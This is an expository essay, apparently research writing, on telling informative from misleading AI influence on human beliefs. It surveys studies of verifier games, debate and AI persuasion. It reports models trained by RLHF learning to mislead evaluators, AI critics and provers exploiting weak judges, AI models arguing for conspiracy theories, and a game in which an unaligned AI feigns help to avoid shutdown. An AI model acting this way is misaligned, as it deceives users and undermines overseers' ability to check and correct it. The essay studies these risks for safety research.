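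The independence is a claim about interventions, not about individual runs. With identical balls, one sequence of 20 answers would still have convinced the person, but the AI has no information about which one. The protocol therefore depends on keeping the coin tosses secret, because a second camera behind the person's back would let the AI pass every round with identical balls.

### A checker who makes mistakes

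The person with the balls only has to compare each answer with a coin toss. Zhang and colleagues allow for human error in a more realistic task, where a conference organiser checks an AI's claim that a schedule has no conflicts. Before the exchange begins, the organiser lists all J requirements, for example that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records.

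If the schedule has a conflict, a correctly executed check exposes it with probability at least 1/J. If the organiser executes each check correctly with probability at least c, a false claim passes a round with probability at most

q = 1 − c/J.

The organiser rejects the schedule after any failure and accepts it after n passes, where n is large enough that qⁿ ≤ δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of accepting a false claim is then at most δ, even if the AI adapts its answers to earlier rounds. The bound c has to hold whatever the AI says, so an AI that could confuse the organiser with a long answer might invalidate it.

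The guarantee can require many rounds. For a list of 20 requirements, with c = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the organiser needs 60 passes. Each round is another chance to reject a good schedule by mistake. Even if the AI always cites the right records, the guaranteed probability of accepting a good schedule is only 0.99^60, or about 0.55. Going through the list once would take 20 checks and miss a conflict with probability at most 0.01, so random draws are a poor choice here.

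Randomised checks are more useful when a false claim fails a large share of the possible checks. For example, the claim that identical balls differ fails half of all rounds. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which five short randomised checks of a matrix product meet both error targets, but redoing the multiplication with the same total effort does not. They assumed the figures for mental effort instead of measuring them.

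Their experiments used AI models as both prover and verifier, so they don't show how reliably people would carry out such checks. The verifier rejected most of the wrong answers that the prover was told to defend. But a verifier needs enough knowledge to ask useful questions. *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports good results for AI verifiers on chemistry and physics questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, the verifier lacked that knowledge and its verdicts were close to chance.

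### A sender that learns what the checker misses

Most people who check AI output have no proven bound on their errors. At best they know how often they have accepted false claims so far, a part of discernment that experiments can measure. Suppose 80% of an AI's claims are true, and a checker accepts true claims with probability 0.95 and false ones with probability 0.20. If the AI then learns a way of arguing that gets false claims accepted with probability 0.90, the results for 1,000 claims are:

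| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 760 | 760 |
| False claims accepted | 40 | 180 |
| False share of accepted claims | 5% | 19% |

The share of accepted claims that are false almost quadruples, although the AI makes no more false claims than before and the checker follows the same procedure.

The figure of 0.20 was an average over the messages the AI sent, but δ must cover the most convincing message it could send. One way of arguing succeeds with probability 0.90, so δ was at least 0.90 from the start. When the claim is false, the two ways of arguing differ by 0.70 in their probability of success, so the arrow was live in that context even while the checker's record looked good.

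Training can cause this change without anyone intending it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve. People had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. After the model was trained with a reward based on human judgements of similar answers, people's acceptance of its wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, while its accuracy barely improved.

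In a programming task, Wen and colleagues found that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write partly incorrect programs that passed all the evaluators' tests, and evaluators accepted wrong programs 18.3 percentage points more often.

### Training the checker along with the sender

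A prover-verifier game is meant to prevent this by training the checker against a sender that looks for the checker's weaknesses. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used school mathematics problems with known answers to train a small verifier model to recognise correct solutions and a larger prover model to play two roles. The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. Training alternated between the verifier and the prover over several rounds.

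The verifier became harder to fool. People given 45 seconds per solution became better at judging the helpful prover's work but worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's work. Kirchner and colleagues warn that the decline comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws. If it is correct, the same training that makes true claims easier to check also produces a prover whose false claims are harder to reject.

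Their version of soundness is weaker than the formal one because it only requires the verifier to withstand a limited set of attacks by models similar to the prover. The independence therefore holds only for the arguments found in those attacks. The helpful prover was also less accurate than a model trained only to give correct answers, a gap known as the legibility tax.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this loss of accuracy by leaving the original solver unchanged and training a separate model to translate its solutions into a checkable form. The paper leaves human evaluation to future work, so we don't yet know whether people can check the translated solutions more reliably.

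### True evidence for a false conclusion

A perfect check can fail to protect the human if it covers the wrong claim. Suppose an AI runs a program on ten inputs and the program crashes on seven. The AI reports only the three successful runs and attaches their logs. A human who checks all three logs will find them accurate and may conclude that the program works.

The check correctly passes the true claim "the program ran successfully on these three inputs". The human's conclusion is broader, and nobody has checked it. If the program is faulty, reporting three runs leads to a very different belief than reporting all ten. The message therefore still has an effect in the context "conclusion false", even though every statement in it passed the check.

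Selection of this kind has occurred in the medical literature. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared journal articles with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies must report all such trials to the FDA when they seek approval for a drug. The two positive trials of the antidepressant vilazodone appeared in journals, but the five negative ones did not. Checking the two articles against the FDA's conclusions would have revealed no discrepancy.

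Across the four newer drugs that Turner and colleagues studied, the average effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA data. Some trials were left out of the journals, and some published ones were presented misleadingly. This selective reporting appears to have exaggerated the drugs' benefit without reversing the conclusion that they work. In the program example, the omitted runs would reverse the conclusion.

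One remedy is to check a different claim, that the report includes every result. This requires a complete list that the sender does not control, such as the FDA's files or the organiser's list of requirements. Another is to assume that any missing results are unfavourable, an idea that *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) traces to 1981 economic research by Grossman and Milgrom. This works only if the reader has reason to think that results are missing. The paper also cites research in which a journalist's selection of true observations distorts the beliefs of people who do not correct for it.

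AI training can make selective truth more harmful. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) estimated how much four kinds of misleading language harmed users before and after RLHF. The harm from paltering (misleading someone with selected truths) nearly doubled and became the largest of the four. People can't simply leave the problem to AI checkers, either. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gave AI judges a verdict covering claims that were literally true but omitted important context, and found that the judges used it too rarely.

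### Adding an opponent

A second AI could point out the missing results. In the AI safety method called debate, two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, either a human or another AI. The usual comparison is consultancy, where a single AI argues for an answer. An opponent could give the judge indirect access to the truth, because it can expose the flaw in a wrong answer, and a correct answer may have no flaw to expose.

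The opponent has to be able to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes arguments that break a claim into many parts, exactly one of which is wrong, so that neither debater can feasibly determine which. The paper proposes having the opponent assign probabilities to the parts, so that it can express doubt without locating the error.

Debate has given some protection against a sender that learns to exploit its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to make the judge accept wrong answers. With a critic trained alongside it, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic,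 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments it wrote ever longer critiques and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. A judge who almost always sides with the critic blocks informative messages along with misleading ones. Kenton and colleagues prevented this with limits of up to 150 words per critique, which also restricted what an honest critic could explain.

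*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports errors on correct and wrong answers separately. The study tested five pairs of AI models on programming and logic problems, with the weaker model in each pair as judge. In three pairs, adding a critic reduced the judge's acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while its rejection of correct answers stayed roughly the same. This pattern would weaken misleading influence and preserve informative influence.

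In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but their explanation fits the theory. An objection is just another message for the judge to believe or disbelieve unless the judge checks it against the problem, which gives some access to the truth.

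Debate has also helped human judges, but by much less than a small δ would require. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technologies, before and after reading a debate between two copies of an AI model. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser, it did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). Among AI judges, one model improved significantly and another appeared to get worse.

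After the debates, people still chose the false statement 42% of the time. Carro and colleagues reduced this to about 35% in a separate experiment by combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence or a similar measure of influence. Both figures are averages, but δ has to cover the most persuasive case for a false claim.

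## How differently do people respond to true and false AI messages?

Most people judge an AI's claims by whether they sound right rather than by formally checking them. If that judgement were good enough, only true messages would change their beliefs, so a message's truth would act as a context that determines whether it influences belief.

Discernment measures how close people come to this. It is the average movement towards what a true message claims, minus the average movement towards what a false message claims. Some invented cases, in percentage points compared with silence, show how to read it:

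| | True message | False message | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the coin example | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Trusting person with some knowledge | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Very cautious person | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Ideal listener | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The trusting person and the cautious person have the same discernment, but false messages mislead only the trusting one. Independence therefore depends on the effect of false messages, which must be zero while true messages have some effect.

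A human who learns about the coin only from the AI must have zero discernment, because nothing else they know depends on the coin. Participants in experiments usually already know something about the subject, so their discernment could be above zero.

### Arguments for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 adults in the United States. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those whose ratings were between 25 and 75 continued. The researchers then randomly assigned an AI model to argue for or against the theory in a text conversation. An automated fact-check classified about 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing for a theory was nearly always misleading and arguing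 against it was nearly always informative.

The table shows how many points beliefs moved in the direction the AI was told to argue. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| AI model | Against the theory | For the theory | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 | −1.5 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 | 1.0 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 11.0 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
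| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 | 9.2 |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 | −2.4 |

In the first two rows, the 95% confidence intervals for discernment run from −4.0 to 1.0 and from −1.7 to 3.6. If participants had ignored the misleading arguments, discernment would have been about 12 points. False messages still influenced participants, and there is no sign that they did so less than true ones.

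Results for the newer models are mixed. Gemini's figure may be positive partly because it argued for the theory in only 88% of the conversations where it was supposed to. GPT-5.2, also in the experiment, followed that instruction only 21% of the time and usually argued against the theory instead. Belief then fell by 14 points, but this is little evidence of how people respond to false messages, because they seldom received any.

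Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut the misleading effect by roughly two-thirds. Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed. When Costello and colleagues compared only conversations in which the model would have followed either instruction, discernment was 3.1 points (interval 0.1 to 6.1). The model's selective use of true claims probably accounts for much of the remaining influence. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguments for a theory still raised belief by 5.1 points.

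In the first experiment, large changes of mind were more often towards the truth, even though the average changes were about equal. Of the participants who heard arguments against their theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

It is hard to know how much of this is discernment, because nearly every theory was false and the informative message was therefore nearly always the sceptical one. People who find official accounts easier to accept would look discerning, and people drawn to conspiracies would look gullible, whether or not they could tell a good argument from a bad one. To separate discernment from these leanings, an experiment would also need a good number of conspiracy theories that are true.

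### Warnings and corrections

A warning could act as a gate in the human. The consent form in these experiments told all participants that the information might be inaccurate, but the false arguments still worked. Because everyone got the warning, we can't tell whether it reduced the effect.

A correction afterwards had a much larger effect. Participants who had heard an AI argue for a theory were shown a notice that it might have used false information, and then talked to a second AI that rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first two experiments, their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 and 15.4 points, ending slightly below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, participants who had heard arguments against their theory also had a corrective conversation, but their beliefs did not return to the starting level.

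The misleading influence disappeared and the informative influence remained, which is the separation a designer wants. But the second AI did the separating, with access to the full transcript and the first AI's instructions, and with its own instructions to find and rebut false claims. Participants changed their views because of the second AI's message, and the experiment doesn't show that they would have resisted a "correction" that rebutted true claims.

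### True and false headlines

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) separates whether an AI's message is true from whether it pushes belief up or down. Each of 589 participants rated 20 news headlines, some true and some false, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then labelled each headline true or false, sometimes dishonestly, and the participant could revise the rating. About half the participants saw only the label, and the rest also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model.

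An earlier version of the paper, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues' *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), includes the regression tables. Adding up the coefficients gives these average ratings after the AI's feedback:

| Headline | AI's label | Label only | Label and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | "False" (honest) | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False | "True" (deceptive) | 2.39 | 2.64 |
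| True | "True" (honest) | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True | "False" (deceptive) | 2.61 | 2.36 |

Replacing an honest label with a deceptive one raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. With explanations, the changes were 1.03 and 1.41. After deceptive explanations, participants believed false headlines slightly more than true ones.

Danry and colleagues also compared ratings before and after the feedback, and concluded that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones. For false headlines, ratings changed by 0.39 points after an honest explanation and 0.68 after a deceptive one. For true headlines, the changes were 0.54 and 0.94. The 2024 table labels its columns "news headlines" and "trivia items", but the text describes them as false and true headlines. On these figures, discernment would be negative, at −0.29 for false headlines and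 −0.40 for true ones.

Participants' starting ratings explain some of this. Assuming nearly all the changes followed the AI's label, participants began at about 2.0 for false headlines and 3.3 for true ones. They were already leaning the right way, so an honest explanation had less room to move them. For false headlines, honest explanations closed about 40% of the distance to the end of the scale and deceptive ones about 23%, which would make discernment positive by this measure. For true headlines, the figures are 31% and 41%, so discernment remains negative.

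So the effect of the deceptive explanations persists on all of these measures, but whether discernment is positive or negative depends on the scale, at least for false headlines. Costello and colleagues largely avoided this problem by recruiting people near the middle of the scale, which may be one reason they found no general advantage for falsehood.

### Logical validity as a gate

An explanation is logically valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Validity could be a good gate because a reader can check it without knowing the facts.

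For false headlines with valid explanations, a deceptive message raised belief by 0.92 points compared with an honest one. With invalid explanations, the difference was 0.35 points smaller, at 0.57. For true headlines, the explanation's validity made almost no difference.

In the discussion section of the 2025 paper, Danry and colleagues report finding no effect of invalid deceptive explanations on belief in false headlines. The regression in the 2024 version suggests a smaller effect rather than none. Its two coefficients sum to 0.57 and have standard errors of 0.09 and 0.14. The standard error of the sum cannot exceed 0.23, so the sum is at least 2.4 standard errors above zero.

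Even the reduction may not be due to validity. The 2024 version lists 11 false headlines, each with a single deceptive explanation. Four of these explanations are valid and seven are invalid, so comparing valid with invalid explanations also means comparing different headlines. For example, the headline that Elon Musk offered to buy Facebook and delete it has a valid explanation, while the headline that Dick Cheney was hanged at Guantánamo Bay has an invalid one. Readers might have resisted the Cheney story whatever reasons the AI gave. A cleaner test would have both a valid and an invalid explanation for every headline, assigned at random.

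The result also did not carry over to trivia statements. In a parallel experiment with 610 people, deceptive labels had large effects, but neither the presence nor the validity of an explanation made a reliable difference.

Checking validity would, in any case, be an imperfect way to separate true explanations from false ones. One trivia item states that the black box in a plane is black, and the deceptive explanation is that its corrosion-proof paint is matte black. Danry and colleagues classify this explanation as valid, but its premise is false, since black boxes are bright orange. A reader who checked only the logic would accept it. Some of the honest explanations were invalid, so a reader who rejected every invalid explanation would also lose true information.

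### Knowledge, reflection and trust

In a study by Danry and colleagues, people who described themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to mislead about it. When a deceptive explanation supported a false headline, these people were, if anything, more likely to believe it.

However, participants rated their knowledge after the AI's feedback. A convincing explanation could make someone feel better informed, and the message would then affect the supposed gate, as the reassurance did in the earlier example. An objective knowledge test before the experiment would avoid this.

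Scores on a cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people resist a tempting wrong answer, made no significant difference either. Danry and colleagues say this could be a ceiling effect, because reflective people may already do nearly as well as they can.

Trust in AI did make a difference. In the regression for labels without explanations, a deceptive label raised belief in a false headline by 0.81 points at average trust, and this effect shrank by 0.35 points for each standard deviation of trust below average. Extending that line would bring the effect to zero at 2.3 standard deviations below average. If trust follows a bell curve, only about three of the 289 people who saw labels alone would be that distrustful, so the zero is an extrapolation. Participants also reported their trust after the task, which raises the same problem as with knowledge.

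Costello and colleagues measured trust in AI beforehand and found that people with more trust changed their beliefs more, whether the AI argued for the theory or against it. Frequent users of AI changed theirs less. For each person, the researchers estimated the gap between belief after arguments for the theory and belief after arguments against it. The gap averaged 39 points in the most easily persuaded quarter of participants and still 17.5 points in the least easily persuaded quarter. Higher trust seems to strengthen both informative and misleading influence.

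### The amount of information and the time to judge it

A message with many claims gives the reader more to check. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom to measure how conversations with AI models changed people's agreement with political opinions. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion.

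Political opinions are not true or false in the way a coin toss is, so these experiments can't give a figure for discernment. The claims the models made can be true or false, though, and an automated check rated 81% of them accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues then asked whether inaccurate claims persuade people more than accurate ones. Their regression has roughly the form

opinion change = a × (all claims) + b × (inaccurate claims),

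along with a constant. Here b is the extra effect of a claim being inaccurate. They found no significant positive b in any of the three experiments, which means no evidence that falsehood adds persuasive power. For discernment, the important question is whether b is negative. If b is 0, a false claim persuades as well as an accurate one. If b equals −a, people disregard false claims altogether. Finding no positive b is compatible with both.

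Hackenburg and colleagues told the model that one group talked to to use fabricated information. It was not significantly more or less persuasive than the same model told to use facts and evidence. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which is a quarter of a claim in a conversation with ten claims. That corresponds to about 0.08 points of persuasion, so the experiment could not have detected the difference even if people had ignored every false claim.

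Larger changes in accuracy came with larger changes in the number of claims. When told to emphasise information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, 62% of them accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, 78% of them accurate. It was more persuasive when it made more claims, but these included more true claims as well as more false ones, and the averages don't show which kind caused the increase.

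The pace of a conversation might also matter, since a slower one leaves more time for thought. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems persuaded people more effectively than professional canvassers and championship debaters did. After coaching, the experts could match an AI restricted to human speed and message length. The restriction removed the AI's advantage over experts, but that does not mean it removed the AI's influence. It also changed speed and length together, so it does not isolate the effect of having time to think.

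The influence weakens over time but persists. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants a month after their conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original change remained.

### Training that selects for persuasion

Training can get an AI's messages past checks that used to work. In 2024 experiments by Wen and colleagues, a model wrote programs that were harder to read and had fewer of the common errors people look for after it was trained on human approval.

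Hackenburg and colleagues later rewarded persuasion directly. They used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion, then used it to select the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. For open models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although nothing in the procedure rewarded inaccuracy. Training a model to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did not significantly change persuasion.

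Selecting replies reduced accuracy slightly, so a gate tested on one model's messages needs to be tested again after further training. The reduction does not show that people had become worse at recognising falsehoods.

### From a smaller effect to no effect

No human trait or message feature in these studies eliminated misleading influence while leaving informative influence in place. The correction came closest, but it relied on a second AI. Validity at best reduced misleading influence, whereas context-specific independence requires that influence to be zero. Under the instruction to be accurate, arguments for a conspiracy theory still raised belief by 4.6 points per person, down from 11.9. An AI that reached three times as many people would therefore produce more false belief in total than before, which could not happen if the effect were zero.

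In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After arguments against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude's arguments in favour, it rose by 8.8 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Costello and colleagues reasonably take the contrast as evidence that truth has an advantage in what people share, perhaps because people fear for their reputation. But it doesn't show that false arguments have no effect on sharing, or that people privately disbelieved them, since arguments for and against the theory had changed beliefs by about the same amount.

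Small subgroups make this worse. In the first experiment, about 546 people heard arguments for their theory, and the confidence interval for the effect extended about 1.5 points either side of the estimate. For a subgroup of 50 people with similar variability, it would extend about 4.8 points, so a real effect of 4.6 points would fail to reach significance about half the time. Someone who searched enough subgroups would probably find one that appeared unaffected.

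Even a precise estimate of zero difference would be an average, which could hide differences in how individuals respond. Each participant in the conspiracy experiments heard only one side, so nobody knows what the same person would have believed after hearing the other. Participants in the headline study received both honest and deceptive messages, but about different headlines. The researchers also tested only the messages their models produced, which may not include the most convincing ones.

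An experiment to test for context-specific independence would randomly assign people to settings of the proposed gate before they received any message. At each setting, some people would receive a true message, some a false one and some no message, with the truth favouring each side equally often. The gate would separate informative from misleading influence if, at one setting, beliefs after a false message stayed within a narrow margin of beliefs after no message, while true messages still had a clear effect. If beliefs varied as much as in the first conspiracy experiment, estimating the effect of false messages to within one point would require about 2,300 people in each group.

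## Can the sender's situation or aims serve as the context?

A human who learns about the coin only from the AI cannot respond differently to true and false messages. But the AI has access to the coin, so a context that separates informing from misleading might be on the sender's side, in the arrow W → M from fact to message.

### Three rules for the message

Let the regime R be the rule that the AI follows. It is honest (M = W), fixed (M = 1 whatever the coin shows) or lying (M = 1 − W). The human again adopts the message with probability 0.8 and otherwise guesses.

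| Regime | Message if the coin shows 0 | Message if the coin shows 1 | Arrow W → M | P(human's belief is true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 1 | Live | 0.9 |
| Fixed | 1 | 1 | Vacuous | 0.5 |
| Lying | 1 | 0 | Live | 0.1 |

R is a parent of M, so a label on W → M can refer to R. The label is "fixed" because turning the coin over in that regime would not change the message.

The lying regime gets no label because a reversed message depends on the coin as strongly as an honest one. Context-specific independence therefore identifies the AI whose messages contain no information, not the AI that misleads most. The fixed regime still does harm, because when the coin shows 0, the message turns 40% of people from a correct guess to a false belief. This effect cancels out in the average because the message also corrects 40% of people when the coin shows 1.

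In the honest regime, the message informs and never misleads, but no arrow is vacuous, so context-specific independence does not help to identify this context. The signs used in qualitative probabilistic networks do distinguish the regimes, because the influence of W on M is positive in the honest regime, zero in the fixed one and negative in the lying one. The signs depend on taking the message 1 to mean "the coin shows 1". In Sobel's account, lying likewise depends on the accepted meanings of messages, whereas deception depends on how the audience responds to them.

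### A human who doesn't know the regime

Now suppose that the human is a Bayesian, someone who updates probabilities by Bayes' rule, and let B be the probability they give to the coin showing 1. They think the AI is honest with probability 0.8 and in the fixed regime with probability 0.2. An honest AI says 1 only when the coin shows 1, so after hearing 1 the human's belief is

B = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.83.

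After hearing 0, B falls to 0, because only an honest AI sends that message.

If the human's estimate of the AI is right, 0.83 is correct on average. Out of 1,000 conversations, 800 are with an honest AI, which says "1" in 400 of them. The other 200 are with a fixed AI, which says "1" every time and is right in 100. The human hears "1" in 600 conversations, and in 500 of those the coin shows 1.

However, 0.83 is wrong within each regime, because every 1 from an honest AI is true but only half of the 1s from a fixed AI are. The human updates from 0.5 to 0.83 in both cases because R has no arrow to B. For the same reason, no label on M → B can include R.

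A human who thinks the AI is equally likely to be honest or lying would ignore it. To that human, message 1 would be as probable when the coin shows 0 as when it shows 1, so B would stay at 0.5 even if the AI were honest.

### A human who knows the regime

Telling the human the regime adds an arrow from R to B, and the responses change:

| Regime known to the human | B after message 0 | B after message 1 | Arrow M → B |
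|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 1 | Live |
| Fixed | 0.5 | 0.5 | Vacuous |
| Lying | 1 | 0 | Live |

The 0.5 after message 0 in the fixed regime rests on the assumption that the human would treat a stray 0 as an accident unrelated to the coin. Bayes' rule gives no value here because message 0 never occurs in that regime. The assumption would be unnecessary if the AI chose its messages at random, because both messages would occur and both would leave B at 0.5.

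This human, who knows the regime, learns as much from a liar as from an honest AI. None of the three regimes leaves any misleading influence, and informative influence remains wherever W → M is active. Knowing the regime therefore separates the two kinds of influence as a designer wants, at least when the rules are exact. If an honest AI's sensor were wrong one time in ten, its messages would still mislead one time in ten, although a Bayesian human would allow for this by moving B only to 0.9.

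Real people are far from this ideal, since false arguments persuaded participants in the conspiracy experiments despite the warning on the consent form.

The human also needs a trustworthy source for the regime. A lying AI can also say "I am honest," so that message can't establish it. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studies how someone decides whether to trust an adviser with uncertain motives, and concludes that only actions can communicate reliability. Some actions are better evidence than others. In the coin example, an honest AI and a fixed AI both say 1 when the coin shows 1, so even a long run of true 1s doesn't help to tell them apart. A single toss that shows 0 is enough, because the honest AI says 0 and the fixed AI still says 1.

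Even a varied record has limits, because Sobel also describes situations in which a sender benefits from building a reputation and then exploiting it. An AI that reported honestly until deception became valuable enough would, up to that point, have the same record as an honest one.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2018) analyses a closely related uncertainty. A sender commissions a study with an official reporting rule. The rule applies with some probability, called the sender's credibility, and otherwise the sender can secretly replace the report with any message. In the coin example, credibility is 0.8. Their sender chooses the replacement to suit an aim, whereas the regimes above were assumed without explaining where they came from.

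### When the AI's aims determine the regime

Game theorists call communication cheap talk if the messages don't affect anyone's payoff. Suppose an AI gains whenever the human becomes more confident that the coin shows 1, whatever it actually shows, and the human knows this. If message 1 raised the human's belief B more than message 0 did, the AI would always send 1. The human would anticipate this and keep B at 0.5.

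In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own rule, every message the AI sends must therefore leave B at 0.5, so by Bayes' rule the messages are independent of the coin. W → M and M → B then both become vacuous, leaving aside messages the AI never sends.

Shared aims do not guarantee communication either. If the human ignores every message, the AI has no reason to make its messages depend on the coin, and if the messages don't depend on the coin, the human is right to ignore them. Every cheap-talk game has an uninformative equilibrium of this kind.

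Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, study a sender whose aims partly match the receiver's. The sender knows the value of some quantity. In equilibrium, the sender in effect divides the range of possible values into intervals and reports only which interval contains the true value. They show that, under further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two parties' preferences become more similar, provided that the parties play the equilibrium with the most intervals. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it, leaving the theorem unchanged.

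A small case shows how this works. Let W be a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The human wants an accurate estimate, and the AI wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high. Suppose the AI says "low" if W is below a cut-off x and "high" otherwise. The human's best estimates are the midpoints of the two intervals, x/2 and (1 + x)/2. At the cut-off, the AI must be indifferent between these estimates, so its preferred estimate there, x + 0.1, must lie halfway between them:

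x + 0.1 = (1 + 2x)/4, which gives x = 0.3.

The human therefore estimates 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high".

Within each interval, the message doesn't change with W, so the arrow from fact to message has the same partial independence described earlier for different wordings of the same claim. This independence does not separate informing from misleading. Without a message, the human would estimate 0.5. If W is 0.4, the AI truthfully says "high" and moves the estimate to 0.65, further from the truth. With a known aim and a rational audience, the messages reduce the average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031, but they still make the estimate worse whenever W is between 0.3 and 0.575, which is 27.5% of cases.

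The sender's aim can also serve as the context. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, by Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), describes a game in which an AI is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with a human's preferences. The AI knows its type and chooses whether to help. The human sees the choice but not the type, and then decides whether to shut the AI down. An aligned AI gains 1 point by helping and loses 1 by not helping, while an unaligned AI loses 1 by helping and gains 1 by not helping. Either type also gains 10 points if the human leaves it on and loses 10 if the human shuts it down.

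If the human shuts down any AI that doesn't help, an unaligned AI gets −1 + 10 = 9 points for helping and 1 − 10 = −9 for refusing. Both types therefore help, and the human learns nothing about the type.

Let k replace the 10 points. An unaligned AI then compares k − 1 with 1 − k, so it helps if k is above 1 and refuses if k is below 1. The arrow from type to behaviour is live when the AI cares little about staying on and vacuous when it cares a lot. The vacuous case is the dangerous one here, because an unaligned AI escapes notice.

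### What makes a misleading message deceptive

The same independence can have an innocent cause, such as a display stuck on 1. Distinguishing deception from accident requires more information about the sender. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, start from a philosophical definition, on which to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. To apply it without claims about an AI's inner life, they define its terms by behaviour:

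- An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it known the proposition to be false.
- An agent intends to influence something if that influence was the reason for its decision, so that it would have decided differently had the effect already been achieved.
- A sender deceives a target about a proposition if the sender intends to bring about the target's decision, the target believes the proposition and it is false, and the sender does not believe it.

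Two of their examples show what the definition excludes. A submarine crew honestly signals the position of a minefield, but noise in the channel gives the other crew a false belief that the senders did not intend. A tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate calls a ball in when it was out. The umpire intends the player to believe the call, but believes it too.

Applied to the coin, the definition gives different verdicts on the same event. In each row below, the coin shows 0 and the AI says 1:

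| Why the AI says 1 | Does the AI believe the coin shows 1? | Does it intend the human to believe this? | Deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rule, but the sensor wrongly reads 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fixed rule, because the display is stuck | No | No | No |
| Fixed rule, to gain from belief in 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lying rule, to gain from false beliefs | No | Yes | Yes |

The human in the running example believes 1 with probability 0.9 in every row. The AI's beliefs and intentions affect this human only by affecting which message arrives, so they are not parents of B, and no label on M → B can record them.

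Adding the AI's sensor reading, O, to the graph recovers part of the distinction. In W → O → M, a dead sensor makes W → O vacuous and a fixed rule makes O → M vacuous, so the labels show whether the information was lost before or after it reached the AI. But a stuck display and a calculated silence about the facts still get the same label, because the difference between them is why the AI follows the rule, which the labels don't record. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs and intentions.

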